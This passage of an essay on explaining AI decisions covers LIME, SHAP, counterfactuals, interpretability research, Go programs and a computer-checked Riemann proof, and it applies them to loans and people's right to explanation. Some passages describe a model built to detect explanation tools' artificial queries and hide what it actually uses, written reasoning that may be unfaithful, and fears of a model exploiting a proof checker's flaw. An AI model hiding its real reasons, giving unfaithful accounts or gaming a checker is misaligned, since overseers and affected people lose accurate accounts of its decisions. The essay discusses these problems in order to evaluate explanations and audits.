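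LIME can still find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always in posts about atheism, a quirk of the dataset that the accuracy figure did not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may not be faithful if the black box behaves in a complicated way even close to the case being explained. A developer can check this by measuring how well the surrogate reproduces the black box's predictions on the variants.

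SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, instead divides a prediction among the features. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The payoff here is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average risk. A feature's share, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

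M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the average prediction when one knows only the features in S. The factorial fraction makes the result an average over all the orders in which one could learn the features.

Suppose half of all applicants have heavy debt, and half of those at each debt level have a seasonal income. The average risk is then 15%. It is 26% for people with heavy debt, 22% for people with a seasonal income, and 40% for people with both.

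| Order of learning | Points due to debt | Points due to income |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 26 − 15 = 11 | 40 − 26 = 14 |
| Income first | 40 − 22 = 18 | 22 − 15 = 7 |
| Average | 14.5 | 10.5 |

The two shares add up to 25, the difference between 40 and 15. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME's explanation lacks the first property, since its sum missed the prediction by 3.1 points.

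The proof takes v as given, but v can be defined in more than one way. A different model might ignore income and predict a risk of 40% for heavy debt and 4% for light debt. Suppose half of applicants have a seasonal income, and 80% of them have heavy debt, compared with 20% of people with a steady income. Learning that someone has a seasonal income then raises their expected risk from 22% to 32.8%, because it suggests heavy debt. If v reflects this, income gets 5.4 of the 18 points, even though the model never uses it. If the calculation assumes that the features are independent, income correctly gets zero, but the method must then run the model on combinations of features that rarely occur. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way and use the second as an approximation.

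Even a correct Shapley value does not show how features interact. An applicant told "debt 14.5, income 10.5" could not guess that seasonal income does not count against applicants with little debt. Shapley values are also hard to calculate, because 40 features form about 1.1 trillion sets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) reports that a special algorithm can compute exact values efficiently for decision trees, including large combinations of trees such as XGBoost, but that developers have to approximate them for deep neural networks.

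A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. In our example, either of two changes would have secured the loan. Light debt would have lowered the applicant's risk to 4%, and a steady income would have lowered it to 12%.

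Anyone who can run the model can confirm a counterfactual statement by entering the altered record. These statements are exactly true of the model, however complicated it is, and the lender does not have to reveal how the model works. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before they apply again.

Counterfactual statements are narrow, however. The lender chooses which one to give, and an applicant who hears only about income may not realise that paying off debt would also have worked. The smallest change is not always one the person can make, so Wachter and colleagues often prefer several varied counterfactuals to the single closest one. Some changes also require others, as when a higher income requires a new job. A counterfactual holds only for the current model.

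### How explanations go wrong

LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they gave the same applicant different numbers, 26.7 and 18.7 from one method and 14.5 and 10.5 from the other. They agreed on the order here, but on real data they often don't. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they met such conflicts in their daily work.

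For example, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to a combination of credit-risk models. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but LIME's most important feature, owning one's home, came eleventh under SHAP. A lender that reports the main reason for its decisions could therefore give a different reason if it switched from one method to the other. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because the methods measure different things and the average would not correspond to either.

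*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a typical rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It argues that much of this disagreement is harmless in itself, because methods that calculate different quantities can be expected to disagree. It is more worrying when the same method, with the same settings, gives different answers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP over repeated runs.

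SHAP had a different weakness in that study. Patel replaced exact ages with age bands and kept the same type of classifier. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP values then changed substantially even though the predicted class stayed the same. The overall ranking of features barely changed. SHAP was thus fairly reliable about which features mattered in general, but much less reliable about one person's case, which is what a refused applicant wants to know about.

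Explanations sometimes differ because the models themselves differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models that made the same predictions and found that different types of model could still get different SHAP values. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, so a lender's choice between equally good models can change the reason an applicant is given as well as the result.

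Another way to test an explanation is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a faithful explanation should change completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some explanation methods proved insensitive to the model's weights. A heat map from such a method may convincingly outline the animal in a photograph because it traces edges already in the image. Other methods produce different explanations when the input is transformed in a way that makes no difference to the model.

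A lender that wanted to refuse people from a certain district could also build a model that hides this from LIME and SHAP. Both methods explain a decision by running the model on artificial applicants, many of whom have combinations of details that no real person has. The lender could train a filter to recognise these applicants, so that the system used only income and debt for them and used the district for real applicants. LIME and SHAP would then report that income and debt caused a real applicant's refusal, when the district did. An auditor would have a better chance of detecting this with pairs of realistic records that differ only in the district, although a good enough filter might flag some of those as artificial too.

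### The French regulator's trial

In June and July 2021 the ACPR tested what outsiders could find out about real credit models (Dupont, 2022, *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*). Four banks supplied nine models that predicted default or a close substitute for it. The models ranged from combined logistic regressions to a neural network and used 7 to 322 variables. Teams of professionals and students could submit applicants' details and receive predictions, but had no access to the models or the training data. Each group had two days, including time to present its results.

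The teams could rank the variables, show how the predictions changed with each one, and explain individual cases. SHAP was the most prominent method, and many teams also trained a readable model to imitate the whole black box. They had much more trouble working out what was inside the black box, and Dupont concludes that inferring the type of learning algorithm from the outside is extremely difficult.

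As a further test, the ACPR had included two random forests that differed only in their training data. For one of them, the bank had added extra cases of people who defaulted without any earlier banking incident, so that model gave less importance to earlier incidents. The teams could see this difference but could not establish its cause, because a difference in the models' structure might also have produced it. Good explanations of a model's behaviour therefore did not reveal a distortion in its training data that a supervisor would want to know about.

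The difficulty of explaining a model depended more on the number of variables than on the type of model. Random forests were sometimes as hard to explain as more elaborate combinations of models. When many variables were correlated, it was hard to choose the relevant ones and explain them to a reader. Implausible applicants, such as a 50-year-old student, sometimes had a significant effect on the results, so artificial cases can distort an explanation even without deliberate manipulation.

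The teams also had to balance fidelity to the model against what the ACPR calls sobriety, meaning that a layperson can easily grasp the explanation. Some described typical customers and explained how the model treats each one, which is easy to follow but less accurate for unusual people. One team looked for the smallest group of variables that would, with very high probability, keep the outcome the same whatever values the other variables took. This gives a short explanation that leaves out only variables that have little effect or matter to few people.

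The trial lasted only two days, and a supervisor with legal powers could ask for the code and data, so the trial is better evidence about what an outside auditor can do with access to predictions alone. It is weak evidence that the winning explanations were faithful, because the jury judged technical achievement, innovation, presentation and usefulness to banks and regulators. The ACPR also did not ask teams to assess whether the models' decisions were justified.

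### Images and language

With tabular data, a lender can at least compare the black box with a good interpretable model. In image recognition and language, no simple model performs nearly as well as the black box. Seet and colleagues trace the difference to the structure of the data. The columns of a loan file can be in any order, and each one means something by itself. A single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, and the same cat can appear anywhere in the picture. A decision tree that splits on one pixel at a time can't capture this, nor can one that splits on single words capture how a word's meaning depends on the rest of the sentence.

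Post-hoc explanations of images usually mark the areas that most affected the output. LIME does this by hiding patches of the picture and recording how the prediction changes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is everywhere. Similarly, a heat map may show that the network relied on a dog's head, but not whether it used the ears, the fur or the collar.

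Developers can instead build a readable stage into the network. A concept bottleneck model first estimates the values of concepts that people have chosen, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. A person can read and correct the estimates. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy falls if the chosen concepts omit something relevant. Later versions recover the accuracy by also passing other information to the final step, but people can't interpret it, so part of the reason for an answer may again be hidden.

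### Looking for readable parts inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its answers. A network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Early work on images found that the first layers detect edges, while deeper ones respond to more complex patterns. If each neuron stood for one idea, researchers could label them all and read the network like a long scorecard.

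A single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Researchers often try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the neurons' activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of candidate features. They then look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour.

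Explaining a network through its features is stronger than using a heat map because researchers can test the explanation by intervening. If they believe a feature stands for "the text is in French", they can switch it off and see whether the network stops writing French. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activity, is weaker evidence because it shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

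The results are still partial. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found by sparse autoencoders may play no causal role, and that a circuit may be only one of several mechanisms behind the same behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of a word), but a language model's answer may contain thousands of tokens.

The tools can also misdescribe the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a widely used kind of tool on a small artificial network whose workings were known. The network reached its result in several successive steps, but the tool could describe it as a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matched the network's behaviour but was wrong about how the network produced it. One response is to rely less on such tools. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,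 Arora, Wu and colleagues found that one class of ordinary neurons in language models gives descriptions as compact as those from sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits directly on those neurons.

### Training a network to be readable

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

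They then measured capability and readability separately. Capability was how well a model predicted the next token of code. For readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a set standard, then counted the remaining connections. They removed each part by freezing it at its average activity.

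At equal capability, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models. When the total number of weights stayed the same, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, so the models became easier to read and less capable. But a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions. Developers could therefore recover some of the lost capability by making the model larger.

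Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. They had difficulty keeping models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights readable, and they doubt that the method will ever produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

For simple tasks, the explanations are unusually complete. The circuit that closes a quotation has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later step finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model still did the task when the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit, but performed badly when they disabled only the circuit.

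Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new cases is much better evidence of understanding than an explanation that merely sounds right. However, the team examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

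*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on small models trained on stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful to the original network, with worrying results. In a nonsense task, the network had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The removal procedure found a circuit of about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate, although there was no reason to expect one in the original network. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 parts.

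In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …" with a pronoun that matched the first name, in this case "him". Because the examples always paired a man with a woman, a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The procedure often found only this shortcut, which fails when both people are men or both are women. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using another method.

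Drori blames the procedure for extracting circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. He mostly switched removed parts off completely, whereas OpenAI froze them at their average, which he thinks may have given more faithful circuits. His results are a reason to distrust circuit size as a measure of readability unless someone has checked the circuit on new cases.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights could be explained. They set a weight to zero, found the passages where this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. In two sparse models, where most weights are zero, the rules passed for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense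 models. Sparse training helped, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description. Even the rules that passed only describe when a weight matters, which does not fully explain what it does.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead allows only a few neurons in certain layers to be active at once. Most neurons then each respond to a single idea, and moderately wider layers can make up for the worse predictions that extreme sparsity causes. If this holds in larger models, making a model readable may require a much smaller sacrifice than it did in OpenAI's experiments.

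### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also model output, so it may be plausible as an explanation without describing what led to the answer.

A lender could test whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful by giving the model the same loan application twice, once with an added note that the branch manager dislikes the applicant. If the note turns an approval into a refusal and the written reasoning mentions only debt, the reasoning is not faithful. Passing the test would not prove that the reasoning is faithful, since it might mention this note and leave out some other influence that nobody tested.

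OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) considers a model's written reasoning useful now for spotting behaviour such as deception, but calls relying on it fully "a brittle strategy" that may fail over time. Using written reasoning this way is reasonable for monitoring, where a warning is valuable even if others are missed. It is less suitable for explaining a decision to a refused applicant, who would receive one account and have no way to check it. The second level of the ACPR's scale of explanations accepts justifications that a model has learned to produce, so a system could reach that level with fluent but false reasons.

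### What each kind of model allows

Explaining a powerful model after training avoids part of the trade-off. A lender using a black-box model can give exact counterfactuals and, if the model is tree-based, calculate exact Shapley values after choosing how to define them. But it cannot get a complete account that a clerk could read and check, as the scorecard provides. Images and language have no comparable readable model, and the most reliable explanations cover small parts of small networks.

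| Model | Explanations available now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short scorecard or small tree | Complete local and global explanations, read from the model | The reader may not understand the features |
| Boosted trees or random forest | Exact counterfactuals and Shapley values | Shapley values hide interactions and depend on definitions |
| Neural network for tables | Exact counterfactuals, estimated Shapley values, LIME | Estimates can vary or be unfaithful |
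| Neural network for images | Heat maps, readable concepts if built in, some tested features | Heat maps show where, not how |
| Small weight-sparse language model | Nearly complete circuits for a few simple tasks | Extraction can produce false circuits |
| Large language model | Tested accounts of some behaviours, written reasoning | Accounts are partial, and reasoning may be unfaithful |

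## Games: when an unexplained system is acceptable

Nobody can yet give a complete account of how a large neural network reaches its outputs, so people who want the most capable systems have to decide where they can do without one. Games are the usual example. The argument for accepting an unexplained game-playing program has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rules settle who won, so anyone can tell whether the program succeeded.
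2. Developers can test the program in millions of games like those it will play.
3. Mistakes cost little, and the cost falls on people who chose to play.
4. An explanation would therefore add little protection.

Developers can test game programs much better than most other learning systems. If a program wins 600,000 of a million test games, its true winning rate against those opponents is very probably within 0.1 percentage points of 60%. If a lender's model is right about 88% of 2,000 held-back loans, the lender knows its true accuracy only to within about 1.4 points. The lender also waits years to find out who repaid, while the developers of a game program see every result as soon as the game ends.

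### What a win can verify

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) sorts AI outputs by whether people can check them without knowing how the system produced them. A third party can check some outputs directly, for example by looking at a photograph labelled "cat" or doing a biopsy to see whether a mole is cancerous. In what Robbins calls "game scenarios", people judge an output by whether it contributes to a clear win or loss.

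His example comes from the 2016 Go match between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that one estimate put the chance of a player choosing it at 1 in 10,000. People watching thought it strange at best, but came to see it as brilliant as the game went on, and AlphaGo won. They could recognise a good move without an explanation of how AlphaGo had found it.

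One win is weak evidence about one move, though, since AlphaGo might have won in spite of it. Robbins says only that a win lets people "somewhat" evaluate a move. Developers can get stronger evidence by having the program play on from the same position many times. If it wins 55% of 10,000 games after the surprising move and 52% of 10,000 games after the usual one, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the surprising move is better, at least between players like those in the test. A lender can't test a loan decision this way, because it can't observe the same applicant's next five years both with and without the loan.

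Robbins contrasts these cases with a program that picks the best candidate for a job. Even if the new employee does well, a rejected candidate might have done better. Employers also disagree about what makes a candidate good, so they have no agreed result to check the choice against. He puts generated text in the non-verifiable group too. People can check the facts in a text, but there is no single correct text to compare it with.

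Loans are harder to classify than Robbins suggests when he treats a refusal as non-verifiable. A lender can check a forecast of default by making the loan and seeing whether the borrower repays, but can't check it after refusing the loan. Whether people can check an output may therefore depend on what they do with it.

### Low stakes and verifiability can come apart

A friendly game of chess has low stakes and a result that anyone can check, so it is easy to mistake which of these properties makes an unexplained system acceptable. Other uses have only one of them, or neither.

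| | People can check the output | People cannot check the output |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | A move in a friendly game | The most beautiful of someone's holiday photos |
| High stakes | A mole labelled cancerous | The best candidate for a job |

Nobody can verify that a photo is the most beautiful, but a poor choice does no harm, so the program needs no explanation. The mole is the reverse case. Robbins argues that a doctor who will order a biopsy anyway gains nothing important from knowing why the program flagged the mole. (He goes on to deny that post-hoc explanations ever have ethical value.)

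His argument works for the moles that the program flags. But if the program labels a cancerous mole harmless, the doctor may not order a biopsy, and then nobody finds the mistake until the patient is ill. Being able to check an output protects people only if someone checks it in time.

In a game, a late check on the system's output is acceptable because only the game is at stake. Onlookers recognised the quality of move 37 only after Lee had to answer it. Where mistakes are serious, verifiability can replace explanation only if the output is checked before anyone acts on it.

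### Weaknesses that winning records hid

The second premise refers to games "like those it will play", and this condition proved hard to meet for Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponents were not good at Go in general, but they won nearly every game by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Other superhuman programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

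Even a million test games can miss such a fault. Suppose a program blunders in a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10 million. A test of a million ordinary games then has about a 90% chance of containing no example. An opponent who knows about the fault can steer towards that position every time, which raises the program's failure rate from one in 10 million to almost every game. The test result therefore applies only to the kind of opponents used in the test.

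In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs: versions of KataGo trained on examples of the weakness, repeated rounds in which an attacker and a defender each learned from the other, and a Go program they built on a different type of network. Some of the repaired programs defended well against the attacks they had seen, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Even amateurs can learn to see the danger that the programs miss. Go should have been an easy case, since the programs are so strong and an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves.

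The researchers found the Go program's weakness by testing it against hostile opponents, without an explanation of how it worked. The finding is mainly a reason to test for the worst case as well as the average, rather than to require explanations of Go programs.

An explanation might help more with the repair. Tseng and colleagues ruled out one type of network as the cause. They suspect the fault comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and so meets only opponents that share its blind spots. Developers can add more training examples of the fault, but unless they know what the program gets wrong internally, they can't tell whether they have removed the source.

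A rare blind spot in a game program matters little to someone playing at home, because the program is still an excellent opponent. It matters more to anyone who assumes a system is reliable because its average performance is superhuman, particularly where other people could gain by making it fail.

### Players have interests beyond the result

The third premise, that losing a game is the worst that can happen, holds for a program that plays as an opponent. A games company may also use machine learning to catch cheats or to decide what to sell to each player, and those uses can have worse consequences than a lost game.

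An online chess site might have a million players, 1% of whom cheat by copying a program's moves (the figures are invented). If the site's detector catches 90% of the cheats and flags 0.5% of the honest players, it flags 9,000 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so more than a third of the players it flags are innocent. A banned player can lose their reputation, prize money or access to games they have paid for.

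When a chess site's detector flags a player for cheating, the result of the game cannot settle the matter, because it does not show whether the player had help. An honest player sometimes finds the same move as a program. To answer the accusation, the player needs to know which games looked suspicious and why. The site has some reason to withhold details, since a full description of the detector would help cheats avoid it, but this does not justify a ban with no explanation.

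*The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies profile players. It cites a review of 13 patents for making money from video games, almost all of which used players' data to decide when to show adverts and offers. Loot boxes, which contain random virtual items, rely on some of the same psychology as gambling, and companies often market games to children. The horror game *Nevermind* estimates players' stress and, for entertainment, adds dangers when their stress rises. A company could use a similar estimate to judge when a player is least likely to resist a purchase.

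Choosing to play a game doesn't mean choosing any of this, and Melhart and colleagues report that players are often unaware of what companies collect and infer about them. A company can profit from a player's profile even if the profile is inaccurate. It can also check whether an offer led to a sale, but the player can't check whether the company timed the offer to exploit a weakness.

One remedy they discuss is an "open player model", an added module that shows players what the system predicts about them and how it behaves. It could in principle require few resources, because developers can keep it separate from the main system. Companies may resist it, since they tend to treat their data and models as trade secrets. A single game can contain both an opponent that needs no explanation and a sales system that needs one, so "game" is too broad a category for deciding how much explanation to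 require.

### Explanation for learning

People may want an explanation so that they can play better, even where it protects nobody. Robbins describes chess commentators who look at a program's recommended move and ask, "What is the idea there?" A grandmaster who suggested the move could reply that it takes space in the centre and uncovers an attack on a rook. The audience could then look for similar chances in their own games. If a program gives only the move, they learn little that they can use in other games.

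Some of what chess programs learn matches human ideas. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the network's internal activity. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers that drive its best play. An explanation in familiar terms could therefore leave out much of what makes such a program strong.

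Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with an inferior line it had also considered, and solved

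minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity along the inferior one. The condition requires the pattern to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the inferior one throughout. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, keeps most of them at zero, so the concept stays compact.

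To find out which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each one and tested it on new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They worked on three or four concepts each and received no names or descriptions for them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

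| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough that White could later give up the queen (9 points on the usual scale) for a bishop and a knight (6 together), a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

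This evidence is encouraging, but the study was very small. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odder moves. All four grandmasters studied the selected concepts, so the results do not show how much they would have gained from other AlphaZero positions. The weaker AI version learned less from random positions, but the same may not be true of world champions.

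The grandmasters also learned from examples, not from an explanation of AlphaZero's reasons. The researchers describe some of the concepts but warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. People can evidently learn something from a system that nobody can explain, but a method that works for world champions may be of little use to a beginner, who would need the idea in words.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

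Computer-checked mathematics separates correctness from understanding more clearly than any game does. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, in effect limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

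The next day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, volunteers certified the result after four kinds of check:

1. Experts had vetted the formal statement, to make sure that it really expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement.
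4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Using several checkers guards against a fault in the kernel itself. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and that some people feared a model might exploit one to avoid doing the real proof. He had not seen a model do this unless asked, but he still built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

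The Lean check is stronger verification than any winning record because it covers every step and leaves no case untested. A million games are a sample, and a clever opponent may find a position outside it. People still have to understand the statement, because a checker can't verify that it expresses what mathematicians meant, but they don't have to understand the 17 million lines that prove it.

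The check also covers only the formal proof, not any readable account released with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined an earlier OpenAI result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof released with it. Similarly, a reader could wrongly assume that a post-hoc explanation is faithful because the output it accompanies is correct.

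A proof matters for more than its correctness, so mathematicians cannot simply accept this one as Go players accept a winning move. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many have said of chess and Go. Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao (2026), had already objected to treating famous problems as a benchmark in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution almost always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until they could be taught from a textbook. An unreadable proof can settle the question without giving mathematicians any new ideas to discuss or teach.

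Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. He thinks it may take many people to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this need not be a defect. He agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but disagrees with them about how people will reach it.

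The low-stakes premise matters little in this dispute, because the Lean check already protects against a false theorem. People want an explanation because understanding is a large part of what the proof is for. Whether they need one can depend on how they use the result. A mathematician whose own theorem begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" can drop the "if" once the proof passes the check, while someone who wants to know why the primes behave this way needs a proof that people can follow.

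Such a proof did not yet exist in early December 2026. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three new results by how far people had "digested" them and put this one last. Landymore (2026) says in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages.

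Others have begun to shorten and explain the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed it with his own computer checks. In his 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, he derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements that he does not prove outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a much shorter derivation that still leaves a central estimate unproved.

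## Decisions about people's interests and rights

Someone who is refused a loan has to rely on what the bank tells them, because there is no final score or proof checker to show whether the decision was right. How much explanation the bank owes them depends partly on what is at stake, which may be an interest, a right or both.

An interest here is something that would make a person's life go better, such as a loan, a job or a state benefit. A right is a claim that others have to respect even when they could do more good overall by ignoring it. Nobody has a right to a loan from a particular bank, so a bank that turns down a risky applicant sets back that person's interest without wronging anyone. But the applicant has a right to equal treatment, so the bank may not refuse people because of their race, even if doing so would improve its predictions. A defendant has a right to a fair hearing,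 guilty or not. Some goods are both interests and rights, such as a state benefit for a person who meets the legal conditions.

Better predictions serve people's interests more fully than their rights. Suppose a benefits office decides 50,000 claims a year and gets 98% of them right (the figures are invented). A system that got 99% right would save 500 people from a wrong decision. Another 500 would still get one, and none of them could tell from the accuracy figure that their own decision was wrong. Each of them has a right to contest the decision, but they can hardly use that right without knowing something about how the office decided.

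### Vredenburgh's argument

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh builds on this point in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its developer kept it secret, so teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

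1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has costs that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. People have an important interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to decision-makers and to plan their lives around the rules.
3. Opaque algorithms and complicated bureaucracies threaten that interest.
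4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. Institutions that people cannot avoid therefore owe them explanations.

The second premise covers three abilities that people want: to have some say in the rules, to adjust their behaviour to them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. A borrower might object to a lending rule, pay off the right debt before applying, or correct a false record. Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid because the institutions either use coercion or distribute goods that matter to justice.

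She takes punishment as an example. On a widely held view, a state may punish people only if they had a chance to obey the law. If a state enforced secret laws and convicted only people who had broken them, its verdicts would be accurate but unfair, because nobody could have set out to avoid punishment. By the same reasoning, a lender might owe an applicant an explanation even for a correct refusal, because the applicant may want to qualify next year.

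The fourth premise is less obvious, because evidence of unfairness can sometimes substitute for an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs, took a personality test for each and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father complained to the federal agency that handles job discrimination. The family could act even though nobody had explained the rejections. But Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have known that they had grounds for a complaint. Some employers, for instance, treat a credit score as a sign of trustworthiness. A rejected candidate who hears only that their credit score counted against them is unlikely to know that it was meant to measure trustworthiness, or that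 it does so badly.

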